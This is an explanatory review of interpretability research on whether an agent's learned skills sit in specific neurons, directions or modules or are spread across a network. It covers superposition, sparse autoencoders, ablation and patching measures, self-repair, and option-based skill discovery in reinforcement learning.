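# Do Learned Skills Localize in an Agent's Network or Stay Distributed?

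## Agents, skills and the parts of a neural network

A neural network that has learned several skills stores them all in one set of numbers. A robot's controller may open drawers and stack cups, and a language model may write code, translate, and refuse dangerous requests. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, disagree about how such skills share the network. A skill is *localized* if it has its own part of the network, which a researcher could find and name, and *distributed* if it depends on many parts that other skills also use.

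An agent receives observations, chooses an action, and then receives new observations that depend partly on what it did. An agent's policy network is a neural network that maps these observations to actions. For a program that navigates a grid maze, the observation is a picture of the maze and the output is a score for each direction of movement. Engineers usually train such a program by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. A policy for a robot arm takes in camera images and joint angles, often with a written instruction, and repeatedly outputs small movements of the gripper. A language model that calls tools takes in text containing the user's request and whatever the tools have returned so far. Its actions are also text, but a surrounding program runs some of that text as commands, for example to search the web or run a test, and adds the results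 to the model's next input.

For such an agent, a skill is a pattern of behavior that the network can produce in many situations and that an observer can score, such as reaching the exit, putting the cup in the sink, or writing code that passes its tests. (Reinforcement learning also has a stricter notion, the option, which has its own starting conditions and stopping rule.) This definition covers only outward behavior, so it leaves open whether anything inside the network corresponds to the skill.

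Whether skills localize matters for safety because a behavior confined to one part of the network would be easier to control. Developers could monitor that part while the agent runs, or delete it and leave the rest alone. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) argue for deletion because a coding assistant carries a great deal of knowledge it never needs, and a narrower system might have fewer dangerous capabilities and be easier to verify. But if an unwanted behavior shares its parts with useful ones, deleting those parts damages both. And if several parts can each produce the behavior, deleting one may change nothing.

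### Weights, activations and units

A neural network's weights are the strengths of its connections. Training sets them through a great many small adjustments, and they normally stay fixed while the agent acts. Activations are the values the network computes from the weights and the current input, so they change with every observation. Skills persist in the weights, but most methods for finding skills examine activations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) regard this as a general shortcoming of the field.

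The smallest candidate location for a skill is a neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice for f is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Networks that process images often use convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights at every position in the image to compute a weighted sum there. The resulting grid of activations is a channel. In a maze-playing agent, a channel can work as a map, with high values wherever a particular kind of object appears.

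Language models, and many recent robot policies, are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (for text, words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original input and everything the earlier layers have added. Some layers consist of neurons and are called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). The others consist of attention heads, each of which moves information from one token's stream to another's. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can remove one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in that layer.

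Neurons, channels and heads are *units*, parts defined by the architecture. A skill need not correspond to particular units. A layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a *direction* in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as 0.6 of neuron A and −0.8 of neuron B. When A has the value 2 and B the value −1, the activation along this direction is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A single neuron is a direction that runs along one axis, and several directions together span a *subspace*. In the residual stream, directions are the only sensible candidates for where a skill is located, because no individual coordinate is special. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. In layers of neurons, the individual axes do have meaning, because the nonlinear function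 acts on each neuron separately.

The *module* is at the other end of the scale. It is a group of units that are more strongly connected to each other, or more similar to each other in function, than to the rest of the network. Engineers sometimes build modules in, but more often any modules a network has form during training, and researchers have to find them.

### One set of neurons per skill, or every neuron in every skill

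A small robot policy might have 300 neurons and three skills: opening drawers, picking up cups and wiping tables. In a fully localized network, neurons 1 to 100 are used only for drawers, 101 to 200 only for cups and 201 to 300 only for wiping. If the first 100 are set to zero, the robot can no longer open drawers but does everything else as well as before. In a fully distributed network, each skill is a different pattern of activity over all 300 neurons, so setting the same 100 to zero makes the robot somewhat worse at everything without removing any single skill.

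The distributed view took its modern form in the 1980s, largely through the work of Geoffrey Hinton. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the definitions that researchers still use. In a local representation, one computing element stands for one entity, whereas in a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements stands for each entity, and each element helps represent many entities. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) examined how networks could learn such patterns. In a distributed representation, a memory has no particular location. While its pattern is inactive, the memory exists only as a tendency of the connections to re-create that pattern, and each connection also helps store many other patterns.

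The distributed scheme was attractive because it generalizes. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes many weights very slightly, all in the direction that helps the new pattern. The pattern for gorillas is similar and uses the same units, so the network also becomes more likely to indicate that gorillas like onions, even without being trained on that fact. For unrelated patterns, the small changes mostly cancel out. A local scheme needs an extra mechanism to generalize this way, since changing the chimpanzee unit leaves the gorilla unit as it was. The drawback of sharing is interference, in which a change that helps one item harms another. In the same way, an agent that learns to pull drawers might then learn to open doors more easily but become worse at pushing buttons.

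Hinton and colleagues expected a brain or a large network to have separate modules for very different kinds of content, with distributed patterns inside each module: "local at a global scale but global at a local scale." A claim that a skill is localized therefore means little without a stated scale.

Skills in a trained network can be partly localized and partly distributed, and the degree depends partly on the network's random starting point. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two composite skills, each of which required working out whether the number of ones among certain input bits was odd. The two skills used different bits, so the task didn't require them to share neurons. The researchers then removed as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore the first skill with a little retraining. Often they could also restore part of the second skill, so the remaining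 neurons had served both. In other networks, which differed only in their random starting point, the same procedure removed the second skill permanently. Further training with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights toward zero separated the skills much more cleanly.

Michaud and colleagues found less structure in a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B. When they pruned it to specialize in Python code, removing neurons at random worked about as well, after retraining, as removing the ones that seemed least important for Python. This result is suggestive, but retraining may restore some of what pruning removed, and they concede that a better method of choosing neurons might have improved the results.

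### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

"Distributed" covers two different arrangements, as Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, a note that shares its title with the 1986 chapter, points out. Take four shapes in four colors, sixteen objects in all. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one per object. A code with one neuron for each color and one for each shape needs eight, and a red square activates two of them. Olah calls this composition, and it is easy to interpret, because every neuron still means one thing. But four neurons would also be enough, since four on-off values have sixteen combinations. In that dense code an individual neuron means nothing in particular, and later layers cannot in general pick out "red" with a weighted sum. Olah treats this as the extreme case of *superposition*, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. (A feature, in this literature,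 is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as a color or a topic.)

Researchers proposed superposition to explain why many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Attention heads are also polysemantic, according to Sharkey and colleagues. Superposition would clearly be useful in a transformer's residual stream, which has too few dimensions to store each neuron's output separately. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has.

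Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show that superposition can happen. Its input x is a list of n artificial features, each of which is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector h with only m entries and then reconstructs it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

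Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the smaller space. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and every feature always present, the network kept the five most important features, represented them at right angles to one another, and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it stored more than five, at first by giving some pairs of features opposite directions.

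Two features sharing one dimension show why this helps. If feature 1 points up a line and feature 2 points down it, then h = x₁ − x₂. With b set to zero, the network reconstructs feature 1 as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and feature 2 as ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When only one feature is present, the result is exact, because the ReLU removes the negative value that would otherwise appear for the absent one. The features interfere only when both are present, which happens in 1 in 400 inputs if each occurs independently in 5 percent of them. Without the ReLU, the network can do no better than keep the top m features.

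Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks. If it carries over to agents, the skills that overlap with the least interference should be those an agent never needs at the same moment, such as opening a drawer and wiping a table.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, a researcher who wants to study them one at a time has to pull them apart first. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the one under study. It takes an activation vector a and computes a long list of feature strengths z, often many times longer than a itself. From these it rebuilds the original as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

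z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc),  â = W_dec z + b_dec

In its standard form, training minimizes

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many features at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, a dictionary larger than the layer could reproduce the activations in many uninformative ways. The penalty favors solutions that reconstruct each input's activations from a few directions, which researchers hope are the ones the network uses.

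The reconstructions lose a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million features. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had them. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

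### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, went further and rejected superposition as the explanation of the classic polysemantic neurons, including some that Cammarata had helped discover, attributing them instead to flaws in an older image architecture, made worse by weak tools. Cammarata also counted the positive and negative activations of each neuron in one language model as separate units, and estimated that about 90 percent of these units have one main job. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata acknowledges, depends on what counts as one job.

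Cammarata's colleagues made firmer measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the specialized blocks of one model, selecting them anew at each step, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. In a pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models with the same 2.9 percent limit on the rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, although their number grew about twentyfold.

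Much of this argument is about how many jobs a neuron has, which is a separate question from how many neurons a skill needs. Each neuron in a network could have a single job while each skill still depended on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found something close to that for facts. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer, yet making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the simple job of promoting the word "John", and the model depends on it for two unrelated facts, the name of the fourth Gospel's author and the name of a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper.

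Such a neuron may still be good enough for monitoring. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Deletion is a harder test, because removing the "John" neuron to erase the network's representation of the password cracker could also damage its representation of the Gospel author.

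## What it means for a skill to be localized

Saying that a skill T is localized in a set of network parts S can mean at least five separate things: T can be read from S, S is necessary for T, S is specific to T, S is sufficient for T, or T can be edited through S. For example, a part of the network that is good enough for monitoring a behavior may be useless for deleting it.

### Five claims and their tests

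Readability is the weakest of these. Researchers record the activations of S on many inputs and label each input, for instance by whether a robot is about to open a drawer. Then they train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. A basic score is

readability = (probe's accuracy on new inputs) − (accuracy of always guessing the most common label)

If 70 percent of the inputs come just before a drawer opening and the probe is right 95 percent of the time, readability is the difference, 25 points. The procedure does not involve the network's behavior, so a high score shows only that the information is present.

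The other claims require an intervention. Ablation removes S, often by setting its output to zero, and the loss on T indicates whether S was necessary. But removing almost anything does some damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compared S with a random set C that had the same size and the same mix of component types:

necessity = [A(T, without C) − A(T, without S)] / A(T, intact)

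Here A(T, …) is the network's accuracy on T. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B solved 78.5 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Zeroing five selected attention heads out of 1,024 lowered its accuracy by 40.6 points, to 37.9 percent, and zeroing five random heads lowered it by 6.0 points, to 72.5 percent. Necessity is then (72.5 − 37.9) / 78.5, or about 0.44.

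S is specific to T if other skills survive its removal:

specificity = (drop on T) − (mean drop on other skills)

Removing the five math heads lowered the average on four general benchmarks by 1.0 point, so their specificity is 39.6 points. But a mean can hide one badly damaged skill. If T drops by 40 points and three other skills drop by 30, 0 and 0, the formula gives a specificity of 30. *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models* (Li and Li, 2026) subtracts the largest drop instead of the mean, which would give 10.

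Many parts are necessary for a skill without being specific to it. Bair and colleagues found a few "universal" heads that matter for several skills. Removing one in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered math scores by 81.3 points and code scores by 63.4. Li and Subramani found the same problem in whole circuits, the sets of connected parts that seem to carry out a task. They compared the damage to a task from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing five other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks, the difference was 0.7 points with one method of choosing the parts and 5.4 with another. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4 percent of a typical example's circuit.

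Sufficiency reverses the test by removing everything except S:

sufficiency = A(T, only S) / A(T, intact)

Few sets of parts pass the test in this strict form. When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, the model did poorly. This is unsurprising because solving a math problem also involves reading the question and writing an answer. A weaker version of the test leaves the rest of the network in place. In activation patching, researchers record S's activations in a run where T occurs, copy them into a run where it doesn't, and see whether T appears. In steering, they add a fixed vector v to the activations while the network runs, a → a + αv, where α sets the strength. Success with either method means that S can produce T while the rest of the network is in place.

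Editability concerns the weights, because a change to activations disappears when the run ends. For factual edits, researchers use a rewrite score, which compares the probability p of the new answer before and after the edit:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

If an edit raises the probability that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome from 2 to 80 percent, the score is 0.78 / 0.98, or about 0.80. For a skill, p can be the rate at which the new behavior occurs. A durable change should also hold in new situations and after further training, so researchers need to measure the score again under those conditions.

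### Two examples small enough to check by hand

Suppose a robot opens a drawer whenever the signal reaching its output is at least 1, and two units each supply a signal of 1 when the robot sees a handle. Removing one unit still leaves a signal of 1, so the robot opens the drawer, but removing both eliminates the skill.

Each unit is readable, because it is active exactly when there is a handle. Each is also sufficient to reach the threshold, so neither is necessary alone, though the pair is. Editing one unit to be always active makes the robot try to open drawers everywhere, but editing it to be never active has no effect. An experimenter who removes units one at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. Testing every pair would reveal the redundancy, but a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, and the redundancy might involve three or more heads.

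Superposition causes a different failure. Take a layer with two neurons and three skills, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0),  v₂ = (−½, √3/2),  v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

When a skill is active, the layer's activation equals that skill's direction, and later layers compute the skill's strength, or readout, as the dot product of the activation and that direction. Each active skill therefore has a readout of 1. To delete the first skill, a researcher projects out v₁, which here sets the first neuron to zero. The activation for the second skill becomes (0, √3/2), and its readout falls to (√3/2)², or 0.75, as does the third skill's.

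So v₁ is fully necessary for the first skill but only partly specific to it. If later layers act on any readout above 0.5, the other two skills survive and deleting v₁ seems to affect only the first skill. If the threshold is 0.8, all three skills are lost. Removing the second neuron instead leaves the first skill untouched and cuts the readouts of the other two to 0.25. So neither neuron is specific to one skill, even though each skill has an exact direction.

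### What replaces a removed part

An ablation replaces a part's output with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the part's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input. Some parts never output anything close to zero. As *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out, zero can then act as a strong signal of its own, while the mean comes closer to withholding information. For the same reason, zeroing an irrelevant part can disturb relevant ones later in the network. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), preserving performance under zero ablation required keeping more components. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that does the least damage, to minimize how much the replacement itself adds to the measured loss.

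Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on one scale. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. If a neuron has activation a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing its activation with v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a(x′) − a(x))

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On the true statement, replacing the activation with the midpoint, 4, gives a dose of 0, but replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2. Zero ablation therefore sends later layers a "false" signal twice as strong as usual. On the false statement, the same ablation gives a dose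 of +2 and strengthens the correct answer.

The choice of ablation method doesn't always matter this much. Mean ablation of Bair and colleagues' five math heads lowered performance by 36.3 points, close to the 40.6 from zero ablation, and Li and Subramani's conclusions held under both methods.

### Self-repair

Later layers can also hide the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways, both based on the logit of the model's preferred next token, which is the raw score that the model turns into a probability. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to that logit, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the researchers swap in the layer's output from another prompt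 and let later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers lose an input too. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. They occurred even though DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network at random during training and so rewards having spares. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout as the cause of such compensation.

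Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the logit loss directly caused by removing the head. Perhaps 30 percent of it involved no other component. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and affect the logits more.

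"Self-repair" suggests a spare part that switches on when it is needed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are already at work in the intact model. In four language models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect, and many later directions opposed them. The contribution E of a later direction r was close to a straight line in the dose λ applied to those neurons:

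E(λ) = own + γλ

When γ is negative, the direction is a counterweight, which opposes a signal less as that signal is withdrawn. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ among other directions.

A spare is a second location for the skill, which has to be found before the skill can be deleted, whereas a counterweight only makes the first location look less important than it is. The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands a bottle to someone, the model has to finish with "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of the name, and earlier work had identified eight backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing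 heads one at a time barely distinguished the backups from other heads, with a score of 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Once the three main heads were gone, the score rose to 0.94. But Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit and found that seven were counterweights, so some of the apparent spares may have been active all along.

### Patching a direction that the network does not use

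Ablation tends to understate a part's role. Patching can overstate it, especially when researchers patch a direction rather than a whole unit. To patch from run A into run B along a direction v of length 1, they compute

patched activation = b + (p_A − p_B)v

where b is the activation in run B, and p_A and p_B are the two runs' activations measured along v. Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was in run B.

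Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a three-unit network to show how patching along a direction can mislead. For an input x, the hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The output gets x from the third unit. The first unit also equals x but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along an equal mix of the first two units, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The patch uses the difference between the two inputs in the first unit to change the second, so the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output, even though this patch left that unit unchanged.

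The first unit also shows why a probe is weak evidence, since a probe would read x from it perfectly. Similarly, a goal in an agent's network could be readable in one place but controllable only in another.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way, and looked for the information about which name comes first. Their measure was

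effect = 1 − (preference for the correct name after the patch) / (preference before)

where the preference is the difference between the two names' logits. They trained one direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and another in the residual stream:

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
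| The full activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a component that the layer's output weights map to zero, and patching the full activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They called the MLP result an interpretability illusion but treated the residual-stream direction as genuine.

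Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several developers of DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to the third unit of the toy network, which carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part, as the test prescribes, left only 20 percent of its effect, so the correct unit would fail the test too. They also noted that the MLP direction changed the model's chosen name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues replied that such a direction may only force one answer.

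The reply makes the removal test hard to rely on by itself. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with the full activation, which Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turned into a general check in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the MLP layer, the rest would have to contribute about −55 points. Training that rewards a larger effect favors such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared. By their standard, even the residual-stream direction's effect is somewhat inflated, at 140.7 percent against 123.6 percent.

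An inflated direction can still be useful for steering because it changes the output, but that is poor evidence that the network normally computes the skill there.

### Controls

The most important control is a random set of parts, equal in number to those in S. Without it, an experimenter cannot tell whether removing S damaged a skill or the network as a whole. The random set should also resemble S in other respects, such as depth, since removing early layers usually does more damage than removing late ones. Li and Li matched the number of heads, the range of layers and the positions in the input, and averaged over ten random draws. The same control is useful for probes. If a probe does as well on 50 random neurons as on the 50 a researcher selected, the information is readable but not localized.

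Random sets don't protect against choosing S badly. In one vision-language model, Li and Li picked the 20 heads with the largest effect on each of four skills, such as counting objects and comparing sizes. On their strict measure of specificity, these heads averaged −4.7 points, so removing or patching them typically affected some other skill more than the intended one. Heads chosen for their effect on one skill relative to the others scored 28.4.

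A set of parts may also be tied to the test format rather than the skill. A head that helps the model output the letter A will look like a counting head if the right answer to a counting question is option A. Li and Li selected heads using questions whose answer options were written out in words. The heads scored 40.1 on new questions of that kind but only 6.7 when the model had to answer with an option's label. For a robot, the equivalent check is to move the drawer, change the lighting and reword the instruction before concluding that a set of neurons opens drawers.

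## Skills defined by behavior: options and skill discovery

Before researchers can test where a skill is located, they have to decide what counts as one skill. An agent outputs one action at a time, and nothing in the sequence of actions marks where crossing the room ends and opening the drawer begins. The standard answer in reinforcement learning is the option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999.

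### Options

An option ω has three parts:

ω = (I, π, β)

I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy the agent follows while the option runs, and β(s) is the probability that the option stops when the agent reaches state s. The usual example is a grid world with four rooms connected by doorways. An option for leaving the northwest room by its east doorway could start in any cell of that room. Its policy moves the agent toward the doorway, and β is 1 at the doorway and 0 everywhere else in the room. A second policy, the policy over options, chooses which option to run. That option controls every step until it stops, and then the policy over options chooses again. A single action is also an option, one that always stops after one step.

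If the doorway is six steps away, an agent with a skill for reaching it makes one decision instead of six. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), an agent with such skills can explore through longer, coherent behaviors, trace a reward back to fewer decisions, and reuse the skills in new tasks. The overview adds that these agents could be easier to understand, because a person can follow "reach the stairs" more easily than a list of forces on a robot's joints.

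This kind of interpretability concerns behavior only. The definition of an option doesn't include a network, so the same option could be implemented as a lookup table, a separate network, or a pattern of activity in a network that also runs every other option.

### Option-critic

Early methods for discovering options mostly looked for useful subgoals, such as doorways, and then trained a policy to reach each one. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) instead learns the options' policies and stopping rules together, from the task's reward alone. The researcher specifies only the number of options, and every option may start in any state, so the initiation set I is not needed.

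The stopping rule depends on two estimates of future reward. Q(s, ω) is what the agent can expect from state s if it continues with option ω, and V(s) is what it can expect if it chooses again. The difference is the option's advantage:

A(s, ω) = Q(s, ω) − V(s)

Training lowers β(s), the probability of stopping in state s, where the advantage is positive and raises it where the advantage is negative. In the four-room world, stopping became most likely near the doorways, although the researchers hadn't told the agent that doorways mattered. When the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, the agent with options recovered faster than agents without them.

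But this rule makes options shorter over time. If the agent always chooses the best option, V(s) is the value of that option, so the advantage of the current one can never be above zero. Suppose continuing is worth 0.990 and choosing again is worth 0.995. The advantage is −0.005, so training makes the option more likely to stop, even though the difference may be an estimation error. Options shorten because single actions are always enough to achieve the best possible reward, so the agent can't earn more by keeping an option running. Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01 to the advantage, which would turn −0.005 into +0.005 and lengthen the option.

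Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, justified this margin as a deliberation cost η, which the agent pays whenever it switches options. If an option continues with probability κ at each step and the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ, the average cost per step is

(1 − γκ)η

An option that lasts one step has κ = 0 and incurs the full deliberation cost η. With κ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the cost falls to 0.109η. Without a deliberation cost, the stopping probability in the Atari games soon rose to 100 percent, so every option lasted a single step. With a deliberation cost, the options in Amidar, a game about covering a grid of paths, ran along the paths and ended at certain intersections. The result depends heavily on the settings. In the game Hero, the score rose from 2,625 without a cost to 20,100 with η = 0.02, but a version that also counted future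 switching costs scored 0 with η = 0.005.

Options can also collapse in the opposite way, with one option doing the whole task. The higher policy rarely chooses options that perform badly early in training, so they get little further training and stay bad. In other cases, every option learns to do the whole task. Either way, a network with eight options can end up with only one distinct skill.

Even when the options differ, they share most of the network. In Bacon and colleagues' Atari agent, all options use the same three convolutional layers and the same layer of 512 neurons. Each option has its own 9,216 output weights, which turn those 512 activations into probabilities for the game's 18 actions. When the agent learned the game Seaquest with two options, one specialized in sequences that used the up button and the other in sequences that used the down button. Deleting the first option's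 output weights would remove that option, but all the features it used would remain available to the other one.

### Skills without a task

An agent can avoid both kinds of collapse if it is rewarded for making its skills different from one another rather than for solving a task. The best-known method of this kind is DIAYN, introduced in *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018). At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a skill code z at random, for instance a number from 1 to 10, and the policy receives z along with every observation. A second network, the discriminator, estimates z from the states the agent visits. The agent earns more reward in states that make z easy to guess.

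The full objective is

F = I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S)

Here S, A and Z stand for states, actions and codes. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is large when each skill leads to its own states, and the second when the agent's actions are varied. The third penalizes skills that differ only in their actions. An outside observer can't see how hard a robot arm grips a cup if the cup doesn't move, so a difference in grip alone shouldn't count as a difference in skill. The three terms simplify to

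F = H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z]

Drawing the codes with equal probability fixes H[Z] at its maximum, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm that DIAYN uses already rewards random actions, which takes care of the last term. For the middle term, the agent would need the true probability of each code given a state. The discriminator's estimate q replaces it and gives the reward

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

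With ten equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.1. In a state where the discriminator gives the correct code a probability of 0.9, the reward is log 9, or about 2.2. If two skills visit a state equally often and no others do, the probability is 0.5 and the reward is about 1.6. The reward is zero if the state carries no information about the code, and negative if the state strongly suggests a different skill.

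From this reward alone, a simulated two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forward and backward at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many kinds of curves, though never in a straight line. Fixing the probabilities of the codes was important, because an earlier method that learned them soon drew only a handful of skills.

DIAYN's skills lack an option's starting set and stopping rule. To combine the skills, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a controller that picked a new one at fixed intervals, every 100 steps for the ant and every 10 for the cheetah.

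The boundaries between skills can also be arbitrary. If we ignore the reward for random actions, the best solution for two skills on an empty square grid is to divide the cells evenly between them. Splitting the grid into top and bottom halves is as good as splitting it into left and right halves. Including the reward for randomness makes shorter borders better, so they tend to fall at bottlenecks such as doorways.

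Skills can be easy to tell apart without being useful. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) shows that rewards for distinguishability are highest in familiar states where the skills are already distinguishable, while the agent earns nothing for reaching new states, so the skills cover the environment poorly. According to *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024), two sets of skills can also have equal mutual information when one explores much better. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that skills learned this way do not, in general, include an optimal policy for every task. A list of discovered skills therefore doesn't cover everything the agent could be trained or steered to do.

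### Newer methods

Several newer methods try to give the skill code more structure. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces DUSDi, which divides the code into components that are each meant to affect only one factor of the environment's state. For a mobile robot, one component might determine where the base goes and another what the gripper holds. A reward based on mutual information enforces the separation. The method needs a state already divided into such factors, which camera images do not provide. The separation applies to the skills' effects, so two components with separate effects could still use the same neurons.

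*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) re-weights the skill-discovery reward with scores from a large pretrained model, so that the agent learns skills people would want as well as diverse ones. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) extracts skill hierarchies from recorded observations without knowing which actions produced them, and presents these hierarchies as a gain in transparency.

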